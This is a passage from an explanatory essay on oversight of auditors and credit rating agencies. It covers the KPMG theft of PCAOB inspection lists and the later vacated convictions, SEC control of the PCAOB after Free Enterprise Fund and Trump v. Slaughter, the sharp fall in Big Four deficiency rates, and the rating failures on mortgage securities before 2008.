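Sweet's information would have gone out of date, but KPMG had other sources. Cynthia Holder, a PCAOB inspections leader, passed on confidential information while she was seeking a job at KPMG, according to prosecutors. She joined the firm in August 2015. Jeffrey Wada, who was still at the PCAOB, then began passing her information. The legal blog SEC Actions, in *KPMG Partner, PCAOB Official Guilty Stealing Board Inspection Schedules*, reports that KPMG received a list of inspection targets from Wada in February 2016, the same day SEC staff told KPMG partners they had significant concerns about the firm's audits. In January 2017, after the PCAOB had passed him over for promotion, Wada sent Holder confidential information about that year's inspections, which he called a "grocery list". He also gave her his résumé and asked for help getting a job at KPMG, according to The Accountant.

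After getting the lists, KPMG partners re-reviewed the audits chosen for inspection and revised the working papers. They gave colleagues false explanations for the extra reviews. An inspector could hardly have distinguished a revised file from one that had been good from the start. The revisions also made the chosen audits unrepresentative of KPMG's other work, since nobody was reviewing the other files as closely.

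The scheme came to light in 2017 after Sweet told a KPMG partner that one of her audits was on the list. The partner reported this to her supervisor, and the matter reached the firm's lawyers. The leak might have lasted much longer if Sweet had told only people who were willing to keep quiet.

In January 2018 the SEC charged six accountants over the leak (*Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data*, 2018). KPMG settled with the SEC in June 2019, admitting the conduct, paying a $50 million penalty and agreeing to hire an independent consultant to review its ethics controls (SEC, *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data*, 2019; Accounting Today). The settlement also covered cheating by many of the firm's auditors, who had shared answers to internal training exams or manipulated the scoring.

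The criminal cases against individuals went less well for the government. In March 2019 a jury in New York convicted Wada and David Middendorf, a senior KPMG partner, of wire fraud and conspiracy to commit wire fraud. The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, according to Latham & Watkins' *2nd Circ Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex KPMG Exec*. Sweet, Whittle, Holder and another KPMG partner, David Britt, pleaded guilty.

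None of the six convictions lasted. Wire fraud requires the offender to take money or property. In *United States v. Blaszczak*, an unrelated case about leaks from a health agency, a federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that advance information about a planned regulation was not the government's property. Prosecutors in the KPMG case then conceded that they had not proved the PCAOB's inspection plans were property either. In December 2023 the appeals court sent the cases of Middendorf and Wada back for dismissal, as King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* reports. The trial judge also threw out the convictions of the four who had pleaded guilty, including Sweet's and Whittle's in February 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Ex-KPMG Partners' Convictions Tossed in Cheating Plot* (2024). He vacated Holder's conviction for conspiring to defraud the SEC as well, although it did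 not depend on the property question, according to Bloomberg Law's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out*.

The concession was about the legal status of the information, and KPMG had already admitted what happened. But it leaves prosecutors with a weaker deterrent against the next leak. The original temptation also remains, because skilled inspectors are valuable to the firms they inspect. The PCAOB has at least cut the time a firm has to assemble its final working papers after issuing its audit report, from 45 days to 14, which PCAOB staff say leaves less time for improper changes.

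### Whether inspections improve audits

Falling deficiency rates are weak evidence that audits are improving, since firms might simply be learning what inspectors look for. Several researchers have therefore looked for effects outside the inspection reports.

Auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States must register with the PCAOB, but some foreign governments have refused to let its inspectors in. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. Countries that keep inspectors out may differ in other ways that affect audits, so this comparison is weaker evidence than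 an experiment would be.

Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, used the timing of the first inspections instead. The new regime began to affect companies at different times, depending on each company's auditor and when its financial year ended. They found that share prices reacted more strongly to earnings news once the regime applied. The natural explanation is that investors trusted the numbers more, but as with clients' reactions to peer reviews, that trust could have been misplaced.

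*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017), by Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox, is the study closest to the work of auditors. They examined what firms did after inspectors reported more deficiencies in their audits of clients' internal controls. The firms then gave more clients an adverse opinion, which means that the controls were not effective. The increase included clients whose accounts were misstated at the time and who therefore deserved the adverse opinion, so the firms do not appear to have been merely trying to look strict. Audit fees also rose, which suggests that firms were doing more work and that clients were paying for it.

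These studies use different methods and reach similar conclusions, so inspections probably do some good. But it is hard to estimate from their measures how many bad audits inspections prevent, and comparing the benefit with the cost would require that number.

Audit firms' more basic objection is that the deficiencies seldom matter. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents public company auditors, points out in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that only one of the 312 audits reviewed at the six largest firms in 2025 resulted in a restatement. The deficiency rates in Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026) imply that about 39 of the 312 had Part I.A deficiencies. If so, inspection did not lead to a restatement in at least 38 of the 39 audits with unsupported opinions.

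The PCAOB staff reply that a Part I.A finding is about the audit, whether or not the accounts were wrong. In an opinion, the auditor tells investors that it has done enough work to be reasonably sure of the accounts. Without that work, investors could not rely on the opinion when it came out, even if the accounts later proved correct.

Counting restatements also misses some errors. PwC's Issuer A restated its accounts, but the PCAOB classes the restatement as unrelated to its review, so a count of restatements prompted by inspections would exclude it. Another PwC client re-examined a disclosure about its future revenue in connection with the inspection, found an error, and corrected it in a later filing without restating anything.

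Still, the objection has some merit, because the staff's reply shows that the auditors failed to do their job but not that the failure usually harms investors. If the missing work nearly always confirms the original opinion, it may have been less important than the PCAOB's standards imply. But the firm that skipped the work is also the one that later does it, and it has an obvious reason to hope that its opinion was right. Having someone else do the missing work on a random sample of deficient audits would be better. PCAOB inspectors are poorly placed to do this because they cannot directly examine the company's books.

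## Who controls the PCAOB

The PCAOB's inspectors work for its five members, who answer to the SEC. The SEC appoints the members to staggered five-year terms, approves their budget and can change the penalties they impose. The Board's rules take effect only with the SEC's approval, and the SEC can later delete a rule or add to it. The SEC can also relieve the Board of its enforcement duties if it thinks the public interest requires this. Justice Stephen Breyer reviewed these powers in *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Bd* (2010), a Supreme Court case about whether the Board was constitutional, and concluded that the SEC's control over the Board's investigations was "virtually absolute".

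The SEC can also overturn inspection findings. A firm has 30 days after the final report to ask for a review, as George Kramer explains in the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The SEC can decline the request. If it accepts, it should reverse a finding only if the finding was "arbitrary and capricious", meaning roughly that the Board had no reasonable basis for it. The SEC's chief accountant can make these decisions for it. Courts cannot review an inspection report, so the SEC's decision is final.

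### Two layers of protection

Congress put one limit on the SEC's control of the Board. Under the 2002 Act, the SEC could remove a member only after a formal hearing, and only for willfully breaking the rules, willfully abusing authority, or failing without good reason to enforce the rules against audit firms. Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that the SEC could not have removed a member for cheating on his taxes. A removed member could appeal to a court.

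The SEC's commissioners also seemed to be protected from removal. Both sides in the 2010 case agreed that the President could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the justices assumed this without deciding it.

The case began after the Board inspected Beckstead and Watts, a Nevada accounting firm, published a critical report and opened an investigation, which led to no penalty. The firm sued, along with the Free Enterprise Fund, a nonprofit it belonged to. They argued that the Board was using executive power that the President could not control, and five of the nine justices agreed.

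Roberts's argument for the majority was mainly about blame. If the SEC could dismiss Board members at will, keeping one who did the job badly would be the SEC's choice, and the President could hold the SEC responsible for it. Under a for-cause rule, the SEC can answer that the member has done nothing bad enough to justify removal. The SEC is then responsible only for that judgment, and the President can remove commissioners over it only if it was so unreasonable that it amounted to neglect or malfeasance. The member can therefore stay in office without anyone who answers to voters having decided that he should.

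Roberts asked why Congress would stop at two layers of protection from removal. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not concede that even five layers between the President and the Board would be too many. Officials inside such a "Matryoshka doll" of protections would exercise public power with no elected official to answer for them. Roberts quoted James Madison's description of a chain in which officers of every rank depend on the President, and the President depends on the community. Madison's chain ends the regress of overseers with the voters, who can't do much about officials the President can't dismiss.

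Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, doubted that the second layer made much difference. He worked through the possible disagreements between the President and the SEC over a Board member:

| President wants to | SEC wants to | Effect of the Board member's protection |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the member | Keep the member | None |
| Dismiss the member | Dismiss the member | Stops both, unless they have cause |
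| Dismiss the member | Keep the member | None, because the SEC would not act anyway |
| Keep the member | Dismiss the member | Helps the President, by hindering the SEC |

The protection hinders the President in only one of these cases and helps him in another. In the third, striking it down does not help him, because he still cannot dismiss the commissioners who disagree with him.

Breyer's table seems right about whose decision prevails, but it doesn't show who gets blamed for it. In the third case, the commissioners could privately want to keep a bad member while publicly saying that the law prevents them from removing the member. Breyer replied that commissioners with secure jobs do not need an excuse, though they might still want one to protect their reputations. But the SEC had so many other ways to overrule the Board that it could not have used the for-cause rule as an excuse for long.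 Roberts's argument is much stronger against five layers of for-cause protection than against the two that Congress had created.

Breyer also thought Congress had good reasons for the protection. The Board judges disciplinary cases, and people who judge cases should not have to worry about losing their jobs over a ruling. Its work is technical, and it regulates an industry with a lot of money at stake. The Act had passed the House by 423 votes to 3 and the Senate by 99 to 0, and President Bush raised no objection to the Board's structure when he signed it.

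The majority struck down the restrictions on removing Board members and left the rest of the Act in force, so the SEC has been able to dismiss members at will since June 2010. Beckstead and Watts won its argument about removal, but the Board kept all its powers over audit firms.

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, which is not one of the statute's grounds for removal. A 1935 decision, *Humphrey's Executor*, had upheld Congress's power to limit the president's ability to remove FTC members.

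On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld the dismissals in *Trump v. Slaughter* by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. That 1935 decision had placed the FTC outside the President's control because it classified the agency's work as "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". Roberts, again writing for the majority, replied that an agency uses executive power when it makes binding rules, investigates businesses and takes them to court. He reasoned that the Constitution gives this power to the President, who must therefore be able to remove the people who exercise it. The three dissenters objected that the Constitution does not mention removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887.

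The ruling concerned only the FTC, but the SEC also makes rules and sues people. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the President can now probably remove the members of dozens of similar agencies at will. The Federal Reserve may be an exception. The Research Service reads a second decision from the same day, *Trump v. Cook*, as upholding protection for the governors because of the Reserve's distinct history. Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026) describes *Cook* as a narrow ruling that the administration had not let a governor argue her case. Either reading would do little to protect SEC commissioners.

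The PCAOB has therefore probably lost both layers of protection from the President. In the third row of Breyer's table, the SEC could keep a Board member whom the President wanted to remove, but a President can now threaten the commissioners' own jobs. He may also be able to dismiss Board members directly. The commissioners appoint them, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Court left open whether a President can directly dismiss officials whom an agency's leaders appointed.

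The ruling had little immediate effect on the SEC, which had three Republican commissioners and no Democrats, according to Cooley's *Supreme Court Expands Presidential Authority Over Independent Federal Agencies* (2026). Lynn (2026), in *Post-Slaughter*, expected the number of commissioners to fall to two later in the year. The law forbids more than three commissioners from one party but does not require the President to give the other seats to the opposition. The absence of minority-party commissioners matters for the PCAOB even if nobody is ever dismissed, because such commissioners can rarely win a vote but see the SEC's confidential business and can object in public.

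### The new Board

The SEC's power under the 2010 ruling was enough for it to replace all but one of the PCAOB's members without the 2026 ruling.

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a provision to abolish the Board, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC could change the people in charge of the Board by its own vote, but abolishing the Board required the approval of both houses of Congress and the President's signature.

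Demetrios Logothetis, a former Ernst & Young accountant, became chairman in February 2026. A second outsider joined the Board that month, and a third in August. According to Kramer, the other two members had both worked on the Board's staff, George Botic (the holdover) as head of the inspection program and Laughton in a senior role. So the change in membership was not simply a takeover by people hostile to inspections or ignorant of them.

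The Board's budget also fell 9.4% in 2026, to $362.1 million, and the SEC required it to cut staff. In May the Financial Times reported that the Board was considering further deep cuts. The Board also dropped its requirement for an outside check on firms' quality control.

A 9% budget cut might simply remove waste. These changes are good evidence that the SEC can quickly change the Board's direction, but much weaker evidence that it wanted inspectors to go easy on audit firms. The inspection results published that August made the SEC's motive a more pressing question.

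### From 20% to 8%

PCAOB inspectors found Part I.A deficiencies, the most serious kind, in 26% of the Big Four audits they reviewed in 2022. The rate was 26% again in 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. KPMG had the highest rate of the four in 2025, at 13%, but that was lower than any of the four firms' rates in 2024.

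Kramer doubts that audits improved this much. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he puts the odds against the apparent improvement being due to chance at 14,000 to 1 for the four firms together and 6,000 to 1 for Ernst & Young. An AI model did the calculation and he checked it. A standard test comparing two proportions, with 64 audits per firm each year, gives about the same odds.

These odds are somewhat too long. Ernst & Young had the biggest fall of the four firms, and the odds against at least one of four falling that far by chance are nearer 1,500 to 1. The test also treats each audit as independent, but one flaw in a firm's manual can spoil several audits. If this made 256 audits only as informative as 128 independent ones, the odds for the four firms together would drop to about 300 to 1, which is still enough to rule out luck as the explanation for the whole fall.

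But luck only has to explain part of the fall. Kramer accepts that audits had been improving, and calculates that the trend since 2022 would have led to a rate of 17% in 2025, or 14% if 2022 is left out. Only the gap between these projections and 8% is suspicious.

A projection from two or three samples is very uncertain. If inspectors reviewed about 256 audits each year, the 14% projection has a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points either way, so a result of 8% is not surprising. The 17% projection is less uncertain, and the odds against a result so far below it by chance are about 50 to 1. Steady improvement and some good luck could explain the results, though it would take a lot of luck if the longer trend is the right guide. Kramer also points out that one would expect improvement to slow as the rate approached zero, but it sped up.

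We have independent reasons to think audits were improving. DeFond and Lennox found that firms changed their work after more critical inspections, and deficiency rates had begun to fall before the new members arrived. In March 2025, the PCAOB announced the previous year's improvement in a press release and published a staff study of it. It did neither for the much larger improvement in 2026. Kramer finds this strange, because if the Big Four had found a way to more than halve their deficiencies, the Board should want other firms to copy it. But the Board had new leaders and a shrinking staff, so it may have had other priorities.

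### Whether someone softened the findings

The other possibility is that the audits were about as good as the trend suggested and the PCAOB recorded fewer of their faults. Inspectors might have reported fewer deficiencies because the House voted in 2025 to abolish the PCAOB, which might understandably have made some of them reluctant to challenge large firms. Or they might have reported the usual number, and the Board or the SEC might have removed some. The new members took office after the year of the inspections, so they could have affected the results mainly at this later stage.

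Kramer's evidence for the second version is the dates on the reports. In 2025 all the Big Four reports were dated February 26. In 2026 Deloitte's and KPMG's were dated May 21, PwC's June 12 and Ernst & Young's July 22. If new members had only needed time to learn the job, they would not have approved two reports in May and then waited until July to approve the last. He thinks it more likely that some firms challenged their draft reports and the Board deleted findings. The SEC is less likely to have reversed the findings, because the PCAOB normally publishes a redacted report while the SEC considers a challenge, and none appeared.

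The last report also showed the largest improvement. Logothetis and his chief of staff came from Ernst & Young, as did the SEC's chief accountant. Kramer does not claim that any of them intervened, but he wants to know whether they stayed out of decisions about their former firm. In July 2026 the law firm King & Spalding told audit firms that there had never been a better time to challenge findings.

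This is a reason to investigate, but the dates explain less than they seem to. If Ernst & Young's rate had kept falling at the previous year's pace, it would have been about 19% in 2025, or 12 deficient audits out of 64, but the firm had only three. To account for the difference, the Board would have had to clear nine of the 12, which would be extraordinary unless the inspectors had done their work badly. The combined rate for Deloitte and KPMG, whose reports the Board finished first, also fell by about half, from roughly 18% to 9%. Those firms could have challenged their reports too, but the dates don't suggest that they did.

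The inspectors' comment forms and draft reports would settle much of this. If inspectors wrote as many comment forms as in 2024 but fewer of the concerns reached the final reports, someone higher up probably removed them. The firms' objections and the Board's reasons would then help show whether the removals were justified.

If inspectors wrote fewer comment forms to begin with, the audits may have been better or the inspectors less strict. To find out which, inspectors from outside the PCAOB could reread a random sample of the 2024 and 2025 files without knowing the first inspectors' conclusions. If they found that the first inspectors had missed many deficiencies in the 2025 files but few in the 2024 files, inspections had become less strict. Comparing the two years' results for only the audits chosen for inspection at random would also help, in case inspectors had started choosing easier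 ones. Waiting for companies to restate their accounts would be slow and uninformative, because restatements are so rare.

The Act makes the inspection process confidential, so outsiders cannot see these documents, and the Board could not freely publish its drafts even if they would clear its name. Kramer suggests two ways to get access. The directors who oversee a company's audit can ask the audit firm for its draft report and comment forms, and the PCAOB has said that firms may share such information with them. Congress could also demand the records. Kramer thinks the confidentiality rule would not prevent this, though no court has ruled on it.

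### Accountability and independence

With for-cause removal, the SEC would have had to prove serious misconduct against each member to replace the Board, which would have been much harder. That would have protected inspectors from political pressure applied through the Board. But the same protection would have made it just as hard to remove a Board that had become too friendly with the audit firms, or one that insisted on findings no sensible accountant would support.

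The SEC could still have overruled such a Board. Overruling is in one respect a better tool than dismissal, because the SEC has to identify the rule or penalty it wants to change. If it can dismiss members at will, it may not need to say anything, since members who want to keep their jobs can guess what it would like. Roberts fairly replied that altering the Board's budget or powers is a clumsy way to supervise one member, and that the SEC should not have to "destroy the Board in order to fix it". Overruling also does little about a Board that fails to act, because there is no decision to overrule.

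The stronger objection to the present arrangement is that voters can't tell when inspections become lax. Roberts wanted a clear chain of command so that the public would know whom to blame. The chain is now about as clear as it could be, since both the SEC and the President are responsible for lax inspections. But voters can blame them only if they find out, and the records that would tell them are secret. They would probably learn of it from the next accounting scandal like Enron. Secret inspections and dismissal at will are each easier to defend without the other. Together they give up much of the benefit of both independence and accountability, because the Board can be fired for being strict and the public can't see what it does.

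Congress could improve this without restoring for-cause removal. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies, and suggests requiring a quorum or a supermajority before an agency can act. A supermajority rule would help little while one party holds all the seats. It would be more useful to require the Board to publish its reasons, without naming the company, whenever it deletes a serious finding that its inspectors proposed. The President and the SEC would keep their control, but firms would lose some of the confidentiality that Congress gave them in return for cooperation.

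## Credit rating agencies and the 2008 collapse

Congress gave audit firms a second-tier overseer in 2002. Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, had nothing comparable until June 2007, shortly before many of their ratings collapsed.

One of these ratings was for GSAMP 2006-S5, a security that Goldman Sachs built from second mortgages to risky borrowers. In August 2006, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) gave its safest part their top rating, AAA. Moody's cut that rating to the lowest grade above "junk" within a year, and to junk in December 2007, according to The New York Times (2008).

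Moody's gave its top rating to 9,029 mortgage-backed securities in 2006. The figure comes from the chairman of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crisis, and appears in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*. The Commission later found that 83% of the mortgage securities rated AAA that year lost that rating. Because a security can be downgraded without defaulting, this percentage overstates how many investors lost money, but it shows that ratings meant to be very stable were not.

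### Why investors needed ratings

A credit rating is a letter grade for the risk that a borrower will not pay what it owes. S&P and Fitch use grades that run from AAA down through AA, A and BBB to BB and below, with plus and minus signs for the steps in between. A grade of BBB− or higher is called "investment grade", and anything lower is called "junk".

The ten investment grades leave little room for error because they cover a narrow range of default rates. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) gives Fitch's estimates that 0.19% of AAA corporate bonds default within ten years, compared with 7.26% of those rated BBB−, the lowest investment grade.

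U.S. rules made many investors depend on these grades. In 1975 the SEC began letting brokers hold less capital against bonds with good ratings from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization". Other regulators then wrote ratings into their own rules. Under international standards, for example, banks needed only half as much capital for AAA securities as for other investment-grade ones. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 Senate subcommittee report, points out that such rules increased demand for high ratings and pressured the agencies to grant them.

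Demand of this kind weakens a check that seems to have worked on auditors, who gained clients after good peer reviews. A bank that needs an AAA rating to reduce the capital it must hold will want one whether or not it believes the rating is accurate.

Until 2007, almost nobody oversaw the credit rating agencies. For three decades, SEC staff decided informally which agencies to recognize, and no statute defined "nationally recognized statistical rating organization" until the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006. That Act gave the SEC power to register agencies, examine them and take action against them. According to the SEC, it took effect on June 26, 2007. The mass downgrades of mortgage-backed securities began in July.

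The Act also barred the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. A decent argument for this restriction is that investors might mistake a government-approved rating for a government guarantee, and officials might press agencies to go easy on a struggling bank. However, the restriction meant that the SEC could check whether an agency had followed its model, but not whether the model was any good. PCAOB inspectors can go further and conclude that an auditor had too little evidence for its opinion.

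### Two bonds that may default together

Most of the ratings that failed were for securities built from pools of debt. To create a residential mortgage-backed security (RMBS), a bank pooled thousands of mortgages and sold claims on the payments. It ranked these claims, or "tranches", so that the senior ones lost money only after losses had wiped out the junior ones. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) applied the same structure to bonds or other debts, often including RMBS tranches. About 60% of such "structured" products worldwide had AAA ratings, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds.

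Coval and colleagues explain how this works with two bonds, each of which has a 10% chance of paying nothing and otherwise pays $1. A bank pools the bonds and sells two $1 claims on the pool. The junior claim fails if either bond defaults, but the senior claim fails only if both do.

How often that happens depends on the correlation between defaults, ρ, which is 0 if the bonds default independently and 1 if they always default together. If each bond defaults with probability *p*, the probability that both default is *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 10%, this gives:

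| Correlation | Calculation | Senior claim fails | Matching Fitch grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 + 0 | 1% | Between AA and AA− |
| 0.2 | 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.09 | 2.8% | Between A− and BBB+ |
| 1 | 0.01 + 0.09 | 10% | About BB+, which is junk |

The last column treats the probabilities as ten-year default rates and compares them with Fitch's estimates for corporate bonds. The two bonds are equally risky in every row. The senior claim is safer only because of the assumption that the bonds are unlikely to default together.

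Adding bonds makes that assumption matter more. Suppose that a fifth of the time the bonds either all default or all survive together, and that otherwise they default independently, which also gives any two of them a correlation of 0.2. A claim that fails only if three bonds all default would then fail about 2.1% of the time, instead of 0.1% under independence. With ten bonds, the claim would still fail about 2% of the time, whereas independence implies one failure in 10 billion. The same arithmetic applies to a series of overseers who each miss one fault in ten, if they tend to miss the same ones.

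The agencies knew that defaults were correlated, and their software allowed for it, but they underestimated how strong the correlation could be. Corporate bonds usually default because of problems at a single company, so agencies that rated companies one at a time had little need to measure correlations. With subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit, a fall in house prices was an obvious way for many loans to default together. Large-scale subprime lending was also recent, so there was little data from bad times.

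In March 2007 an investment firm, First Pacific Advisors, asked Fitch about this on a conference call. As Coval and colleagues recount, Fitch answered that its model assumed house prices would keep rising by a few percent a year, as they had for 50 years. Fitch said that if prices instead fell by 1% or 2% a year for a long period, the model would break down completely, and the damage might reach the AA or AAA tranches.

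Errors grew when banks built new CDOs from the tranches of older pools. Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and defaults within a pool had a correlation of 0.2. The middle tranche of each pool, which absorbed losses between 6% and 12%, received a BBB− rating. They then pooled the 40 middle tranches and divided that pool in the same way, and the new middle tranche received a AAA rating.

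That AAA rating was fragile. If the bonds' true chance of default was 7.5%, the tranche should have been rated only BBB−. If the true chance was still 5% but the correlation was 0.4, its rating should have been far below investment grade. The senior tranches of the original 40 pools were much sturdier. Large errors could lower their ratings but would reduce their expected payments only slightly. The more fragile securities, which repackaged other structured products, grew from 2.6% of the market in 1998 to 55% in 2006, according to Moody's.

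### Fees, shopping and too few analysts

An agency could have underestimated correlation no matter who paid it. Other problems came from the way the agencies did business.

Under the issuer-pays model, the bank that arranged a security chose the agency and paid for the rating. The three largest agencies doubled their combined revenue from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly by rating complex securities, according to a statement from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. By 2006 Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from structured products and 32% from corporate bonds, so an analyst who refused to rate a mortgage deal was turning away work in the firm's largest line of business.

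The arrangers also had more ways to get the rating they wanted than an ordinary company did. A manufacturer cannot easily redesign itself to get a better rating. SEC Actions' *SEC Staff Report On Credit Rating Agencies* quotes SEC staff as noting that arrangers could adjust the structure of a deal to reach a desired rating and had substantial influence over which agencies got the work.

This influence allowed ratings shopping, in which an issuer gets preliminary ratings from several agencies and hires the most generous. Shopping inflates ratings even if every agency is honest. If three agencies make independent errors that follow a bell curve, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one grade, the highest of their three ratings will be about 0.85 grades too high on average. If agencies notice that strictness loses business, they also have a reason to relax their standards, which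 inflates ratings further.

Some evidence suggests that issuers shopped for ratings. CDO tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later, as one would expect if issuers stopped looking once they had a favorable rating. But the pattern is only suggestive, because issuers may have had other reasons for using one agency on weaker deals.

The agencies also had too few people for the work. In August 2007 SEC staff used new powers under the 2006 Act to begin a ten-month examination of Moody's, S&P and Fitch. They found that at two of the agencies, hiring for CDO ratings did not appear to have kept up with the number of deals. When the SEC released the findings, its chairman, Christopher Cox, said that understaffed agencies had often cut corners (SEC (2008)).

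Testimony from the SEC (2009) describes how little of the agencies' work anyone had checked:

- None of the three had comprehensive written procedures for rating RMBS and CDOs.
- None verified the data on the underlying loans. They relied on what the sponsor of the security sent them.
- All three restricted analysts from discussing fees with issuers, but the rules still let key people in the rating process take part.
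- At one agency, internal auditors reviewed the RMBS and CDO groups with a one-page checklist of whether the files were complete. The agency could produce only four cases in which the reviewer had sent findings to management, and no reply from management to any of them.

The missing loan checks made the other safeguards less useful. A perfect model of correlation would still have produced bad ratings from false information about borrowers' incomes. More analysts reading the same data would not have helped much either.

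SEC staff also found that the agencies departed from their models without recording why. Griffin and Tang's *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012) examined such adjustments in 916 CDOs and found that one of the top agencies often allowed a larger AAA tranche than its main model supported. The deal features that one would expect to matter explained the adjustments poorly, and CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. If analysts had been using good judgment to correct a crude model, larger adjustments should not have predicted worse downgrades.

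### Bad incentives or honest error

A Moody's manager quoted in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* complained that the firm's errors made it look either incompetent or willing to sell out for revenue.

Moody's chief executive gave a kinder version of the first explanation in *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel*, blaming unprecedented conditions that the firm had not anticipated. He told senators that between 2003 and 2006 Moody's had steadily raised the losses it expected on subprime loans and had required more protection for investors at each rating level. A firm that cared only about fees would probably not have done this. But borrowers were getting riskier over the same period, so the tighter criteria did not necessarily make the ratings more cautious.

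The best evidence that the rating agencies made an honest mistake is that so many others made it too. Regulators tied banks' capital requirements to the ratings. Investment banks held hundreds of billions of dollars of bad assets when the market collapsed, which they would presumably have avoided if they had known what the assets were worth. The bankers' incentives weaken this argument, because those who decided to keep a security were not risking their own money, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that pay at these firms often rewarded short-term gains.

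The issuer-pays model also cannot be the whole explanation, since companies paid for the ratings of their ordinary bonds too. In 2005 a committee of the Bank for International Settlements, an organization of central banks, compared the rating of ordinary bonds with the rating of structured finance. It concluded that conflicts of interest were unlikely to be materially worse in structured finance, and that agencies' concern for their reputations would discourage bad behavior. The committee gave too little weight to how much easier it was to redesign a mortgage deal than a company. It also overestimated the effect of reputation, which does little to restrain an agency when nobody will discover its mistakes until house prices fall.

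Some analysts knew before the collapse that something was wrong. In April 2007 one wrote to a colleague that their firm's model did not capture half the risk of a deal, and that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it". The previous December, a manager at the same agency had written that he hoped they would all be rich and retired before the "house of cards" fell. SEC staff selected these emails from a large number, so they are poor evidence of what most analysts thought.

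The Commission blamed people's decisions and denied that the cause was "computer models gone haywire". I think this separates human decisions from model errors too sharply. The agencies underestimated correlation, which explains why so many ratings failed at once, and an agency paid by investors might well have made the same mistake. Incentives explain why the mistake went uncorrected for so long. First Pacific found the weakness in Fitch's model with a few questions on a phone call. The agencies could have asked the same questions years earlier, and their growing revenue could have paid for the staff to do it. But a more accurate model would have meant fewer AAA ratings, and the issuers could have taken their business elsewhere.

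None of this required analysts to make an explicit bargain with an issuer to hide what they had found. They could approve weak deals because they were busy and the model allowed it. In the terms defined earlier, this looks more like capture than collusion.

### A correction that came all at once

The agencies also caused damage when they finally corrected their ratings. On one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded more than 6,300 RMBS and 1,900 CDOs or put them on watch for a downgrade. Many investors could hold only investment-grade securities, so they had to sell while others were selling too. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the Senate subcommittee thought the mass downgrades were perhaps the most important immediate trigger of the crisis.

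The agencies were right to lower these ratings. The harm came from lowering them late, and from rules that made thousands of institutions act on the same opinions. An overseer that rechecked a sample of its ratings each year would find its errors gradually and force fewer sales at once. But the agencies' follow-up reviews were weaker than their initial ratings, and one agency could not show SEC staff any record of having done such reviews.

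### The SEC and ESMA as second-tier overseers

The SEC responded in February 2009 with new rules. Analysts could no longer negotiate fees or advise an arranger on how to structure a deal that their agency would rate. If an agency relied substantially on a model to rate a structured product, it had to record its reasons for any material departure from the model's result. Agencies also had to publish default statistics over one, three and ten years, and those with many issuer-paid ratings had to disclose the histories of a random 10% of those ratings.

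The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 went further by creating an Office of Credit Ratings within the SEC and requiring it to examine every recognized agency each year and publish a report. The PCAOB inspects small audit firms less often. The office's examiners review conflicts of interest, internal controls, complaints, and staff who leave to work for issuers, among other subjects. The SEC can also suspend or revoke an agency's registration for a class of securities.

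In an early report under this system, SEC staff (2011) raised concerns about every agency, including apparent failures by agencies to follow their own methods. Unlike the PCAOB's reports, which name the audit firm, the report did not name the agency responsible for each failure, so investors could not use it to choose between agencies.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) has directly supervised rating agencies in the EU since 2011, and can fine them or withdraw their registration. EU law, like the American statute, forbids the supervisor to interfere with the content of ratings or methods. But it also requires agencies to use rigorous methods and test them against historical experience, and ESMA can check whether they have done so. ESMA can therefore object to an untested model without having to say what the right rating would be.

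Both systems consist mostly of process review, which would have caught many problems in 2006, including the one-page internal audits and the undocumented adjustments. It would have been less likely to catch the assumption about house prices, because an agency could have written that assumption down, approved it and applied it consistently.

Ratings, unlike most audit opinions, are predictions, so a supervisor can compare them with later defaults. But for AAA securities this comparison works badly just when people need it. In good years almost none of them default, whether or not the agency has estimated correlation correctly. Ten thousand AAA mortgage securities that survive a housing boom are therefore closer to a single observation, that house prices did not fall, than to ten thousand independent successes. A supervisor would learn more by asking, as First Pacific did, what would happen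 to the ratings if prices fell.

### Why issuer pays survived

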